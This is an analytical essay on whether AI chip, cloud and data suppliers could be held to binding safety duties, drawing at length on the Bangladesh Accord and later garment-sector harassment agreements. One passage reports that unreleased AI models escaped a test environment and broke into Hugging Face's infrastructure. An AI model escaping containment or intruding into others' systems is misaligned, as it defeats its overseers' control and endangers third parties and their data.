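# Binding safety standards for suppliers of AI chips, cloud capacity and data, and how they could be enforced

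## Who supplies AI developers with chips, cloud capacity and data, and what could go wrong there?

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, buy or rent much of what goes into them. Their upstream suppliers, which provide chips, computing capacity or data, range from Nvidia, one of the most valuable firms in the world, to little-known subcontractors in Kenya. Work on AI ethics has mostly examined the models themselves or their effects on users, and has examined suppliers far less, as Widder and Wong (2023) complained in *Thinking Upstream*.

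Safety duties could apply to suppliers too. The clothing industry has a precedent: under the 2013 Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, brands took on legally enforceable duties about factories they did not own. Whether something similar could work for AI depends on who the suppliers are, how many there are, and what can go wrong in their part of the work.

### From the chip to the training data

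OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, trains models on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. Nvidia designs these AI chips, which are processors built for training and running AI models, but has no factory to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of Nvidia's processors, and SK Hynix of South Korea is the main supplier of the fast memory they use, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google*.

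The finished chips go to a cloud provider, which rents out computing capacity in its data centres. In October 2025 OpenAI committed to buying a further $250 billion of services from Microsoft's cloud, Azure. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) recorded that deal among thousands in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, the most systematic attempt so far to chart who supplies whom.

Their records also show where some of the data comes from. Data suppliers are companies that collect, license, label or write training data. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta have all relied on one of them, Scale AI, for labelled data. Reddit licenses its users' posts to OpenAI under an agreement that is worth an estimated $70 million and runs out in 2027.

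Anthropic runs its Claude models on four kinds of chip, including Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Google and Amazon design these chips and rent them out through their own clouds.

### How few suppliers there are

Nvidia's chips made up 62.5% of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, and Google's made up 25.4%. Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei supplied nearly all the rest. These figures, which Hindustan Times took from the research group Epoch AI, are approximate. Most estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database have a 90% confidence interval that spans a factor of about two.

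Estimates of Nvidia's share depend on what is counted. Bloomberg Intelligence put Nvidia at 86% of the market for AI accelerators in 2025, according to Los Angeles Times' *Nvidia faces its biggest threat yet* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* reports that JPMorgan found Nvidia's share of leading developers' agreements for future computing had fallen to 39%, from more than 80% in 2023–2025. Nvidia dominates now but may dominate much less in a few years, so a rule written around one company could become outdated.

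A developer that leaves Nvidia for a rival will often still depend on TSMC, which also supplies Nvidia's rivals. TSMC had a record 72.5% of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those shares cover all kinds of chips, including those in phones. For advanced chips alone, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts TSMC's share above 90% as of 2023.

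Cloud capacity is somewhat less concentrated. Amazon Web Services took 26% of worldwide cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Only about a third of that market is specific to AI, so chip ownership is probably the better measure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Neoclouds, the cloud providers that specialise in renting out AI chips, had 5% of the whole cloud market in early 2026 and a substantially larger share of its AI segments, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026).

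Good market-share figures for data suppliers are scarce, and the best evidence is indirect. Cen and colleagues started from 36 model developers and ran Google searches about each one, month by month, from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract every relationship in which one organisation supplies, funds, owns or works with another from more than 13,000 news stories, press releases and blog posts. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most connections. TSMC ranked highest on a separate score for how far upstream an organisation sits.

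To measure concentration they took each company's share *s* of all the relationships in one part of the network, squared it, and added up the squares:

*H* = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

This is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities normally apply to market shares. Its reciprocal, 1/*H*, is the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same index value, so a low 1/*H* means high concentration. The Gini coefficient in the table runs from 0, when every company has the same share, to 1, when a single company has everything.

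| Relationships about | Companies | Share held by the top tenth | Gini coefficient | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 0.881 | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.873 | 27.6 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.764 | 38.2 |

Data is the least concentrated of the three on every measure. However, the index counts relationships, so a ten-billion-dollar contract and a pilot project count the same. Weighting by revenue would probably show higher concentration. About 80% of the links are each supported by a single document. The extraction seems sound. In a random check of 50 relationships, 45 were correct on every point, four had sources that could no longer be checked, and one had the wrong status. A bigger problem is that the most widely connected companies in the data network are Google, OpenAI, Snowflake, Microsoft and Meta, which mostly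 buy data or provide platforms for storing it. The table is decent evidence that dealings in data are more spread out than dealings in chips, but it doesn't include any labelling firm's market share.

The paper also concludes that concentration is rising over time. Two of its measures support this, but the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which suggests a more even network by the paper's own definition.

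Several companies work at more than one layer. Google designs chips, rents computing capacity to other developers and trains its own models, and Epoch AI estimates that it holds more AI computing capacity than anyone else. Developers have started selling capacity too. Anthropic now has 2% of the world cloud market and SpaceX/xAI has 3%, according to ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026). Meta paid $14.3 billion in June 2025 for 49% of Scale AI, which was then preparing training data for Google, and Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips. This complicates any safety duty that requires a supplier to monitor its customers, because a customer may be a competitor or a company whose shares the supplier owns.

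### What can go wrong

There are three kinds of hazard: harm to the supplier's own workers, security or quality failures in what it supplies, and dangerous use by the customer.

Kenyan workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT earned less than $2 an hour, as Widder and Wong recount. When critics objected in 2023, OpenAI replied in part that it had outsourced the work and that the subcontractor managed the workers' pay and mental health. Nike at first gave much the same answer about the factories that sewed its shoes in the early 1990s.

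The clearest recent security failure came in July 2026. OpenAI models that the company had not yet released escaped from a test environment and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site from which developers download models and datasets, according to press reports that Cen and colleagues collected. An intruder with that sort of access could in principle alter data that other developers go on to train with. (Here a developer's own models attacked the supplier, so trouble can travel up the chain as well as down.)

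Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, despite US export controls, according to CSIS. Washington sees a danger in Huawei having the chips, even though they worked as designed, as far as anyone has reported.

An engineer could tour a labelling office, a server hall and a chip plant without noticing that any of these three things had happened, whereas they can see a cracked column when they walk into a garment factory.

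### What makes a standard binding

A standard is binding if it is a written requirement and someone can take a breach of it to a court, arbitrator or regulator with power to order a remedy or penalty. Even a modest contract clause is binding in this sense, without any legislation. A code of conduct on a company's website usually isn't, however strict its wording, because nobody outside the company can do much about a breach.

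There are four routes by which a standard can acquire this force:

- A statute, or a licence that a statute requires, as US export controls do for some chip sales. A regulator or prosecutor enforces it, and people who have come to harm can sue only where the statute lets them.
- A clause in a purchase contract. As a rule only the buyer and the seller can enforce it, so the supplier's workers gain nothing unless the buyer decides to act.
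- A collective agreement with arbitration, which is the form the Bangladesh Accord took. Any party that the agreement entitles to complain, a union for instance, can bring a company before the arbitrator, and a court can then enforce the award.
- A condition of public money or market access. The agency that pays can withhold the money, or the customs service can stop the goods at the border.

How well contracts can enforce safety standards depends on whether the supplier or the customer needs the other more. Widder and Wong discuss the "choosy" customer, who asks whether the people in a dataset consented and whether those who labelled it earned a proper wage. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together account for about 45% of Nvidia's revenue, according to data in the Los Angeles Times, so they could presumably insist on a safety clause, while a start-up waiting for its first chips could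 not.

Restricting market access is useful against hidden hazards because it can put the burden of proof on the importer. The United States, for example, bans goods made wholly or partly in Xinjiang unless the importer can prove that no Uyghur forced labour went into them, so the authorities do not need to find a violation first. Under the other routes, the complainant normally has to show that a breach took place, and people cannot complain about breaches they never hear of.

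### For and against putting duties on suppliers

The argument for regulating suppliers starts from how few there are. A regulator could reach most of the world's AI computing capacity by dealing with about five chip designers, one dominant manufacturer and five large owners of that capacity. Nearly all AI systems depend on infrastructure companies for computing, storage and networking (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, 2025), so refusing to supply a developer would be a serious sanction.

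Chips are also physical objects that must be manufactured, shipped and powered, whereas anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it like any other file. Even outsiders can estimate from company accounts how many chips exist, but an estimate accurate only to within a factor of two can help detect a giant data centre, not a stolen crate of chips.

Suppliers learn about big projects early because developers have to reserve capacity long before they have a model to test. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times relayed a report that Anthropic planned to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years. Google would know the scale of that work well before any regulator could examine the resulting models.

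But a supplier can know that a project is large without knowing what it is for. Critics of chip tracking, in the account by CSIS, argue that a chip's location doesn't show who it serves, since a chip in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor. Companies also tend to have no view of the supply chain beyond the firms they have contracts with. Interviews that Widder and Wong describe suggest that attitudes are part of the problem, as developers near the top of the chain thought their components too general-purpose to need ethical scrutiny, and those further down felt unable to fix what they had inherited. A cloud provider could learn more by inspecting what its customers run, but a provider such as Google might then see a competitor's work.

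The other objection is that rules entrench incumbents. How much they do so seems to depend on the duty. CSIS reports estimates that location verification, which checks that a chip is where its export papers say it is, would cost under $1 million for the software and $2.5–12.5 million a year for a network of servers. Designing a leading AI chip costs upwards of $500 million, so location verification alone would hardly keep a newcomer out. Audits, legal staff and checks on every customer would be a heavier burden on a small neocloud or a labelling firm. CSIS also warns that foreign buyers may turn to non-American chips if they come to distrust American ones, in which case American firms would lose sales and the rule would cover fewer chips.

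This makes a fair case for duties about who buys chips and how much capacity they rent, but a much weaker one for duties about what they use them for. The argument fits data worst, because data has many suppliers and a dataset is as easy to copy as a model. But there are few buyers, and the same names recur among Scale AI's customers. The clothing trade is roughly similar, in that a few brands buy from many factories, and pressure for safer buildings could come from the brands.

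## How did the Bangladesh Accord make factory safety binding?

For three years most brands refused to sign anything that obliged them to make their factories safe. In February 2010 a fire at the Garib & Garib sweater factory in Dhaka killed 21 workers. That April four labour-rights groups, drawing on proposals from unions, published a list of demands that contained much of the later Accord, including expert inspections, public reports and pay for workers during renovations. H&M, Gap, Nike, Walmart and other buyers came to Dhaka to talk about safety. By April 2011 there was a draft memorandum, which the brands and Bangladesh's two garment exporters' associations had agreed to help revise. They did not follow up, according to *The History behind the Bangladesh Fire and Safety Accord* (2013) by Clean Clothes Campaign and Maquila Solidarity Network, two of the groups that were negotiating with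 them.

PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed a memorandum in March 2012, and the German retailer Tchibo signed in September. The memorandum would take effect only when at least four major buyers had joined. Gap had contributed to the text, but announced in October that it would rely on its own factory monitoring. No third buyer signed even after a fire at the Tazreen Fashion factory killed more than 112 workers in November.

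On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Two of the factories inside had been through social audits, the workplace checks that brands commission. On 5 May the unions reissued the memorandum as the Accord and gave brands ten days to endorse it. Campaigners pressed H&M first and then its competitors, according to WSR Network's *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2020). H&M, the largest buyer of Bangladeshi clothes, announced on 13 May that it would sign, and almost forty companies followed within days. The Accord started with 43 companies, two global union federations (IndustriALL and UNI) and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015 it had 220 companies, according to International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*.

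The companies won some changes. The memorandum had required a brand that dropped an unsafe factory to move its orders to another factory in Bangladesh if possible. The early signatories got that duty removed in return for committing to five years instead of two.

### What the brands promised

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) was an agreement between brands and unions, which the factories did not sign. Each brand promised to make its suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs, and to stop buying from those that refused. Factory owners therefore had to meet the rules to keep selling to these brands. A brand that failed to impose the rules breached the agreement, and the unions could take it to arbitration. The Accord thus combined two of the routes to a binding standard, a purchase contract between brand and factory and a collective agreement between brands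 and unions.

Unions and brands ran the programme through a steering committee, with up to three seats each. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards, supplied a neutral chair. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector, who could not work for a company, a union or a factory. The committee could not interfere with his schedule or reports unless there was clear evidence of malfeasance or incompetence.

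The inspector applied one standard to every supplier. A brand could ask him to recognise its own inspections, but his staff still had to visit each factory at least once. The single standard also helped factory owners, since an owner who sold to ten brands previously needed to satisfy ten slightly different codes of conduct.

From the first visit to the loss of orders, the procedure ran as follows:

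1. The inspector's engineers examined the building. He had to make all reasonable efforts to reach every factory within two years.
2. He sent a report within two weeks to the managers, the workers' representatives, the brands and the steering committee, and published it within six. If he found a severe and imminent danger, he had to tell them immediately.
3. The brands that bought from the factory required its owner to finish the repairs by set deadlines.
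4. If the owner would not cooperate, each brand gave notice, then a warning, and finally ended the business relationship.

Because every signatory had the same duty, an owner who refused stood to lose the orders of all the signatories that bought from him.

The Accord divided each brand's factories into three tiers. Those that made at least 30% of the brand's Bangladeshi output received inspections, repairs and safety training. Other major or long-term suppliers, which had to bring the total to at least 65%, received inspections and repairs. For the rest, such as a factory that sold the brand less than a tenth of its output, the Accord provided only a limited first inspection, with more to follow if the engineers found a high risk.

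This let a brand argue that it was not responsible for a small or indirect supplier. The steering committee later largely ruled out that argument. It decided that a brand was responsible for repairs at any factory on its active list within 30 days of the inspection, whatever the factory's tier and even if the brand bought through an agent. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017) quotes this decision.

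Under the Accord, workers could refuse to enter a building that they reasonably believed was unsafe, without losing pay. The campaigners think this right would have prevented the deaths at Rana Plaza, because workers could have refused to go back in after the building first closed. When repairs shut a factory, the brands had to make the owner keep paying the staff for up to six months. Each factory needed a safety committee on which workers held at least half the places, and anyone could take a confidential complaint to the inspector. By November 2017 the programme had resolved 208 complaints, but safety committees had finished their training at only 159 factories, according to FashionUnited's *Bangladesh Accord update*.

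Each brand paid for inspections and training in proportion to how much it bought from Bangladesh, up to $500,000 a year. For repairs, a brand had to negotiate terms that made the work "financially feasible" for its main suppliers, and could choose between better prices, a loan, a joint investment or direct payment. It also had to keep its orders at their previous level for two years, if the business was commercially viable and the factory met the brand's requirements.

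### Why an owner would pay for repairs

An owner who thinks only of profit will repair when losing the threatening buyers would cost more than the work. The profit at stake each year is:

*profit at stake* = *annual sales* × *profit margin* × *share of sales that goes to those buyers*

A hypothetical factory with sales of $10 million and a margin of 5% earns $500,000 a year. If signatory brands buy 60% of its output, $300,000 of that profit depends on their orders, compared with $25,000 for a single brand that buys 5%.

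The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, estimated in 2016 that repairs would cost most factories between $120,000 and $320,000. Fibre2Fashion's *Report finds 2 major barriers to remediation in B'desh* (2016) gives a slightly lower range, $100,000 to $250,000, from an IFC report of the same year. RMG Bangladesh, a trade news site, reported a much higher average of $614,000 from a university survey of 33 factories. The table shows how many years of threatened profit would equal each repair bill.

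| Buyers who threaten to leave | Profit at stake per year | Repairs of $120,000 | Repairs of $320,000 | Repairs of $614,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One brand with 5% of sales | $25,000 | 4.8 years | 12.8 years | 24.6 years |
| Signatories with 60% of sales | $300,000 | 0.4 years | 1.1 years | 2.0 years |

The factory owner would be sensible to lose the small buyer rather than pay for repairs. If the whole group of buyers would otherwise leave, keeping their business recovers the cost of all but the most expensive repairs in about a year.

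The example assumes that the factory owner cannot replace the lost orders. If he could sell half of that output to companies outside the Accord, the profit at stake would fall to $150,000. Each new signatory made lost orders harder to replace, so 220 companies together had far more than a hundred times the leverage of two. Owners also had to believe that brands would leave even when doing so would disrupt the brands' own deliveries.

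Margins matter just as much, because at a margin of 2% the same signatories would put only $120,000 a year at stake. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) describes a "sourcing squeeze" in which buyers pushed down the prices they paid Bangladeshi factories. A brand that demands both repairs and lower prices weakens its threat and leaves the owner with less money for the repairs. Borrowing was also expensive. Fibre2Fashion gives interest rates of 9–18%, so a $320,000 loan at the top rate would cost $57,600 in interest in its first year.

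This is why the clause on financial feasibility mattered. About a quarter of factories needed major structural or other refitting, which could cost up to $1.5 million in extreme cases, according to Ecotextile News' *1 in 4 Bangladesh factories face major remediation costs*. In the invented factory, that equals the profit at stake over five years, the whole term of the Accord. The threat alone might well fail there, and the owner might close the factory or wait for the agreement to expire.

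### The two cases in The Hague

A brand could neglect these duties unless someone enforced the agreement. IndustriALL and UNI tried to enforce it against two global fashion brands in 2016, beginning one arbitration on 8 July and the other on 11 October. They claimed that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable. They asked the arbitrators to order each brand to pay the cost of repairs into escrow and to give the workers hazard pay.

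Both brands denied the claims and objected that the tribunal could not hear them. The Accord required a dispute to go to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide it by majority, before it could be appealed to arbitration. The brands argued that the committee had made no decision. In the second case, its three union representatives had found merit in the charge, its three brand representatives had found none, and the ILO chair did not break the tie.

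The tribunal rejected the objection on 4 September 2017. It found that the Accord did not prescribe the form of a decision, and that a 21-day limit strongly suggested the signatories had not expected an extensive written procedure. The committee had done enough by investigating, hearing from the brands and recording in writing that it could not agree.

This seems to be the most important point in either case. A committee with equal numbers on each side will often split evenly. If deadlock had blocked an appeal, the brand representatives could have kept any company out of arbitration by voting together.

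*The Bangladesh Accord Arbitrations* (Levine and Ambast, 2020) points out that the clause also did not say who would appoint the arbitrators. The clause referred to a UN model law written for legislatures rather than to a set of rules for running a case. Each side named one arbitrator, but they could not agree on a third. The cases went ahead because both sides accepted a standard set of UN arbitration rules and let the Permanent Court of Arbitration, an intergovernmental body in The Hague, complete the panel. Both brands had complained of deficiencies in the clause, and they agreed to these rules only for that dispute. A more stubborn company could perhaps have kept the unions arguing about procedure for years. The next Accord, which took effect in 2018, named the court and The Hague.

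Both cases settled without a ruling on whether the brand had broken the agreement. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018), the parties reported the first settlement on 15 December 2017 and the second on 18 January 2018, two months before the hearing. The tribunal closed both cases on 17 July 2018, after the brands had done what they promised.

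The first settlement's terms are confidential. In the second, the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million going towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to a fund for the unions' work in supply chains (IndustriALL, *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand*, 2018). According to the unions, this was one of the largest payments any brand had made for safety in its supply chain. But the repair money came to at most about $13,300 per factory, or 11% of the lowest figure in the IFC's range, so it could have covered only a small part of the work.

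The cases may have done more good by frightening people. When the unions filed the second case, none of the brand's known suppliers had finished their repairs, and each still had at least one high-risk hazard. A year later, one supplier had raised its share of completed repairs from about 50% to more than 90%. But many others were still near 50%, and IndustriALL naturally chose an example that showed the claim working.

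These cases are limited evidence of strong enforcement. The law firm Covington & Burling represented the unions for free, and a union that had to pay for more than a year of international arbitration might not have brought a case. The brands also settled, so no arbitrator decided how much a brand must spend to make repairs "financially feasible".

### Repairs finished and deaths prevented

The engineers found safety hazards in every factory they inspected. They found more than 80,000 in the first round, which covered 1,100 factories. By the end of the first Accord in spring 2018, they had inspected 2,055 factories, made 25,656 follow-up visits and recorded 134,489 hazards, about 65 per factory. In most cases, no qualified building safety engineer had ever entered the factory before, according to the Maquila Solidarity Network.

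In the last year, factories made steady progress on fixing the hazards found in the first inspections, but few fixed all of them. The figures below come from the Bangladesh Accord's *Quarterly Aggregate Report* (2017), the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* and FashionUnited.

| Report | First-round hazards repaired | Factories at least 90% finished | Factories completely finished |
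|---|---|---|---|
| May 2017 | 77% | more than 400 | 61 |
| Between May and November 2017 | 81% | 603 | 107 |
| November 2017 | 80% | 665 | 120 |

IndustriALL put the repair rate at 83% in January 2018, and it passed 84% as the first Accord ended. Just Style, a trade publication, calculated that the 120 factories that had finished their repairs were about 7% of the 1,699 the Accord was monitoring. The other 93% still had at least one known hazard from their first inspection, more than four years after Rana Plaza.

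The percentages also overstate progress, because they include repairs that owners had reported but no engineer had yet checked. Anner counts 97,235 hazards corrected and verified out of 131,953, which is 74%. An average over all hazards is a poor measure of progress on the worst ones, since an owner can fix many small electrical faults for the price of one sprinkler system. By late 2017, for example, 94.8% of factories had removed lockable gates, a cheap repair that could save many lives in a fire.

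Later reports distinguish more clearly between verified and claimed repairs. The RMG Sustainability Council (2026), the Bangladeshi body that took over the inspections in 2020, had verified repairs for 81% of 95,912 initial findings by 30 June 2026, while owners claimed to have repaired 87%. It lists the repairs most likely to save lives separately. The method changed in January 2026, so the lower rate does not mean that factories have become less safe.

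The number of lives the repairs saved is much harder to estimate. Unsafe buildings killed more than 600 Bangladeshi garment workers between 2006 and the collapse of Rana Plaza, which killed nearly twice as many. Any comparison of deaths before and after the Accord therefore depends mostly on a single building. Public attention after the collapse would also probably have made some owners more careful even without an agreement.

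The strongest evidence that the Accord prevented deaths comes from the most dangerous buildings. Engineers recommended immediately evacuating 17 factories and found that another 110 needed urgent action. Without that action, people would very likely have died in at least one of them. But the original inspections covered only structural, electrical and fire hazards. A boiler exploded at a garment factory in July 2017, and the inspectors' progress reports now cover boilers too.

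The Accord did not regulate pay. The government raised the legal minimum wage from $38 to $68 a month in 2013, but the increase applied to all garment factories, so a rise in pay after 2013 would not show that the Accord had raised wages. Clothing exports grew from about $21.5 billion a year at the time of the collapse to $34 billion in 2018, so the repairs did not drive buyers away on a large scale. Exports might have grown faster or slower without the Accord, and the totals don't measure closures or layoffs at small factories.

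Anner compares national figures over time and finds worse results outside building safety. Violations of workers' rights, including the right to strike, rose by about 12% on his measure between 2012 and 2015. About 228 new unions registered from mid-2013 to the end of 2014, when international pressure was greatest, but the government then began to reject more applications. His comparison has no control group of similar factories outside the Accord, so it cannot show how the agreement affected wages or union rights. It does suggest that the buildings became safer while workers' bargaining position remained poor.

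### The rival Alliance

Walmart and Gap, which had each backed other plans before Rana Plaza, did not join the Accord. In July 2013 they and other mostly North American companies founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety. IFC (2015) described the Alliance as a legally binding five-year commitment between 26 brands.

The crucial difference was that Alliance brands owed that commitment to each other, and unions could not take them to arbitration. Unions have a reason to pursue a brand over late repairs because their members work in the factories, while another brand has little reason to do so, since it gains nothing from winning and might face the next complaint.

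The two programmes did similar work in the factories. Both inspected buildings, demanded repairs and supported a $50 million IFC scheme to lend owners money for the repairs. They also shared findings, and a factory that one programme excluded also lost its business with the other.

That overlap makes it difficult to measure what union enforcement added. An owner who sold only to Alliance brands still knew that the Accord's brands would refuse him if he failed. Even if both programs had finished with identical repair rates, the Alliance's success might have been partly due to the Accord. The two arbitrations are better evidence, because the unions brought them after the brand representatives had refused to find a breach.

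The two groups covered only about 63% of the workers in export factories, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2017), which had counted more than 7,100 such factories with 5.1 million workers. Many of the rest worked for subcontractors, and signatory brands might not know that these subcontractors were sewing their clothes. The Center later estimated, very roughly, that dealing with unsafe subcontractors and with factories under government supervision would cost $1.2 billion.

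### The owners' objection

Factory owners complained that they had to pay for most of the repairs and had no vote on the steering committee. Suppliers could sit on an advisory board, but it had no power to decide anything. They also pointed out that the brands now demanding fire doors had been driving down prices.

A brand owed the programme at most $500,000 a year, less than the average repair bill in a survey of 33 factories. A 2016 study by the IFC and the ILO put the cost of repairs across 3,778 factories at $635 million. Development lenders had made about $187 million in credit available, leaving a gap of $448 million. *Determining the True Cost of Remediating Bangladesh’s RMG Sector* (2017), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, called even the $635 million estimate far too low because it left out thousands of factories and the continuing costs of training and complaints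 procedures.

Brands replied that they paid for the inspections, and that making repairs feasible did not mean paying for them. The Accord's text partly supports this reading, since it lists direct payment as only one of the options, a flexibility that early signatories had asked for. Factory owners also got a two-year promise on orders in return.

The unions agreed with the owners that brands should contribute more. Christy Hoffman of UNI said that brands "must shoulder some of the financial responsibility", and both arbitrations included a claim on this point. As for the owners' lack of a seat, the campaigners' history records that their associations had the chance to help write the 2011 memorandum and did not take it. There was also good reason to keep anyone with a financial interest in a building away from its inspector, because company-controlled inspections had repeatedly passed buildings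 where people were later killed.

That is a reason to keep owners away from the inspector, who was also independent of the brands and unions, but it is a weaker reason to deny them any vote on budgets, deadlines or how to share the cost. The owners were largely right about money. Only a signatory could bring a claim, so an owner whose buyers refused to help had to hope a union would bring one for him. The one settlement with a published figure came to about $13,300 per factory at most, a small part of a typical repair bill. The owners had little reason to defend the programme when one of them challenged it in Bangladesh's courts.

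## Have labour agreements worked for hazards an engineer cannot see?

An engineer from the Accord could find a dangerous column even if nobody in the factory reported it. The column is there on the day of the visit, a building code sets the load it may carry, and the engineer can calculate whether it carries more. Once the owner has strengthened it, another engineer can check the work. Owners could argue about who should pay for a repair, but they could not easily deny that the building needed it.

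Sexual harassment leaves nothing for an inspector to measure, and a supervisor can behave well for the length of a visit. But the women he harasses know about it, and since 2019 unions and clothing brands have signed agreements that rely on those women to report it. In this respect, these agreements are a closer comparison for AI suppliers than the Accord, because a supplier's staff may also know about a breach that no inspector could see.

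### Two agreements on harassment

Managers at three jeans factories in Lesotho threatened to dismiss women who refused to have sex with them, according to a Worker Rights Consortium investigation reported by the German broadcaster DW. The factories belonged to Nien Hsing, a Taiwanese company, and supplied Levi's, Wrangler and The Children's Place. According to WSR Network, the Consortium, a US labour-rights group, advised local unions and women's groups to seek an agreement with the three main buyers, then pressed the buyers to negotiate. The parties announced their agreements in August 2019.

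In January 2021 a supervisor at Natchi Apparel, a factory in the Dindigul district of southern India, murdered Jeyasre Kathiravel, a young worker he had harassed for months. Like most of her colleagues, she was a Dalit, a member of the lowest group in the caste system. The Worker Rights Consortium's *The Dindigul Agreement to Eliminate Gender-Based Violence and Harassment* reports that its investigation found pervasive harassment at the factory and two other violent deaths of women workers that appeared linked to their jobs. In 2022 the factory's owner, Eastman Exports, signed an agreement with TTCU, a textile union led by Dalit women, and three brands signed parallel agreements to back it.

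The table compares the two schemes. The Lesotho details come from the Worker Rights Consortium's *Combating Gender-Based Violence in Lesotho*, its *Initial Fact Sheet* and a joint statement published by the Solidarity Center (2019). Both organisations signed the agreements. The main source for Dindigul is the *Dindigul Agreement Year 1 Progress Report* (2023), which reprints the contract and was published by the union (TTCU) and two allied labour groups (AFWA and GLJ-ILRF).

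| | Lesotho (2019) | Dindigul (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory owner | Nien Hsing | Eastman Exports |
| Buyers | Levi Strauss, Kontoor Brands, The Children's Place | H&M, Gap, PVH |
| Workers' side | Five local unions and women's groups, three US organisations | TTCU and two allied labour groups |
| Coverage | Five factories with about 10,000 workers | Garment units, spinning mills, a printing unit, a hostel and buses, with capacity for about 5,000 workers |
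| Who receives complaints | Workers' Rights Watch, an independent body with a free phone line | Monitors on the shop floor, the union, a complaints committee or independent assessors |
| Who investigates | Workers' Rights Watch | The union and managers, or an assessor if they cannot agree |
| Who decides the remedy | Workers' Rights Watch, whose orders bind the owner | The union and managers together, or the committee or an assessor |
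| If the owner refuses | Buyers make further business depend on cooperation | Buyers must impose business consequences until the owner complies |

In both places the factory owner signed, which owners never did under the Accord. But the Dindigul contract bars Eastman and the union from suing each other over it. If an assessor finds a serious breach, they notify an oversight committee, and the brands then have to act. The brands' own agreements make this legally enforceable, because the labour groups can take H&M, for example, to arbitration.

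Indian law already banned sexual harassment at work and required every workplace with ten or more employees to have a committee to hear complaints, but the factory's committee worked badly. The agreement changed how the ban was enforced. It let the union choose the committee's worker members, gave the committee an independent expert whom both sides had approved, and meant Eastman could lose orders if it ignored a decision.

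### From a complaint to a remedy

A supervisor at the Dindigul factory insulted Amalajyothi, a garment worker, and questioned her character in front of other workers, while demanding that she become a line leader under him. She told the union, which called a meeting with the production and human resources managers. Within a day, the union and the managers had given the supervisor a strict warning. He later apologised, and she took the post. By her account, he no longer raises his voice to any worker.

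Several people shared the job an engineer would do in a building inspection. An appendix to the contract served as the standard, in place of a building code. It prohibits public humiliation and comments about a worker's personal behaviour. Amalajyothi found the hazard, and her colleagues had heard the insults. The union and the managers judged the case and chose the remedy. Someone has to keep watching a supervisor, whereas an engineer can leave after approving a new fire door. To check whether the remedy lasts, TTCU has trained workers as monitors, including 58 for the 1,157 workers in the garment units, or about one for every 20.

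If the managers had refused to act, Amalajyothi could have made a written complaint within six months of the incident. The head assessor would then have appointed an investigator to interview her and her witnesses, away from the factory if possible, before approaching the supervisor. The investigator judges whether the abuse more likely than not happened. Remedies range from training to dismissal. After a physical assault, the remedy must include at least one of the first six on the contract's list, which range from firing to a private apology.

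"More likely than not" is a much weaker test than a load calculation, and some decisions will be wrong. A falsely accused supervisor faces a union that represents his accuser and an employer anxious to keep its customers. The formal procedure gives him a hearing and a copy of the findings. But between April and December 2022, monitors, the union and managers settled every harassment complaint informally, so these safeguards were hardly used.

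A better check is whether other people report the same man. Several workers complained about one senior manager during 2022. The union and Eastman talked to him and then warned him, but he carried on. In November many more women came forward, and Eastman dismissed him.

If *n* people know about an abuse and each would report it with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is:

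*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each witness has a 5% chance of speaking up, the chance of at least one report is 5% with one witness and 64% with 20. If each of the 20 has a 20% chance, it rises to 99%. Complaints should therefore be much more likely to expose a manager who abuses many people over months than a single act that one person saw.

In practice people do not decide independently. If the company sacks the first woman who complains, everyone else's *p* falls at once, which is why both agreements ban retaliation. In Dindigul, if Eastman demotes or dismisses a monitor, the assessor presumes retaliation unless the company can prove otherwise. Nadiya, now a monitor, says that a manager abused her and that she was unfairly transferred just after the signing because she belonged to the union. She says she used the agreement to bring him to justice.

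Another way to find problems that workers don't report is to ask them. The Lesotho complaints procedure is modelled on the Fair Food Program, which the Coalition of Immokalee Workers, a farmworkers' organisation, set up in US agriculture. The programme teaches workers their rights and runs a complaint line, and its auditors also interview a large share of the workforce. Buyers that have joined the programme stop buying from farms that won't correct abuses.

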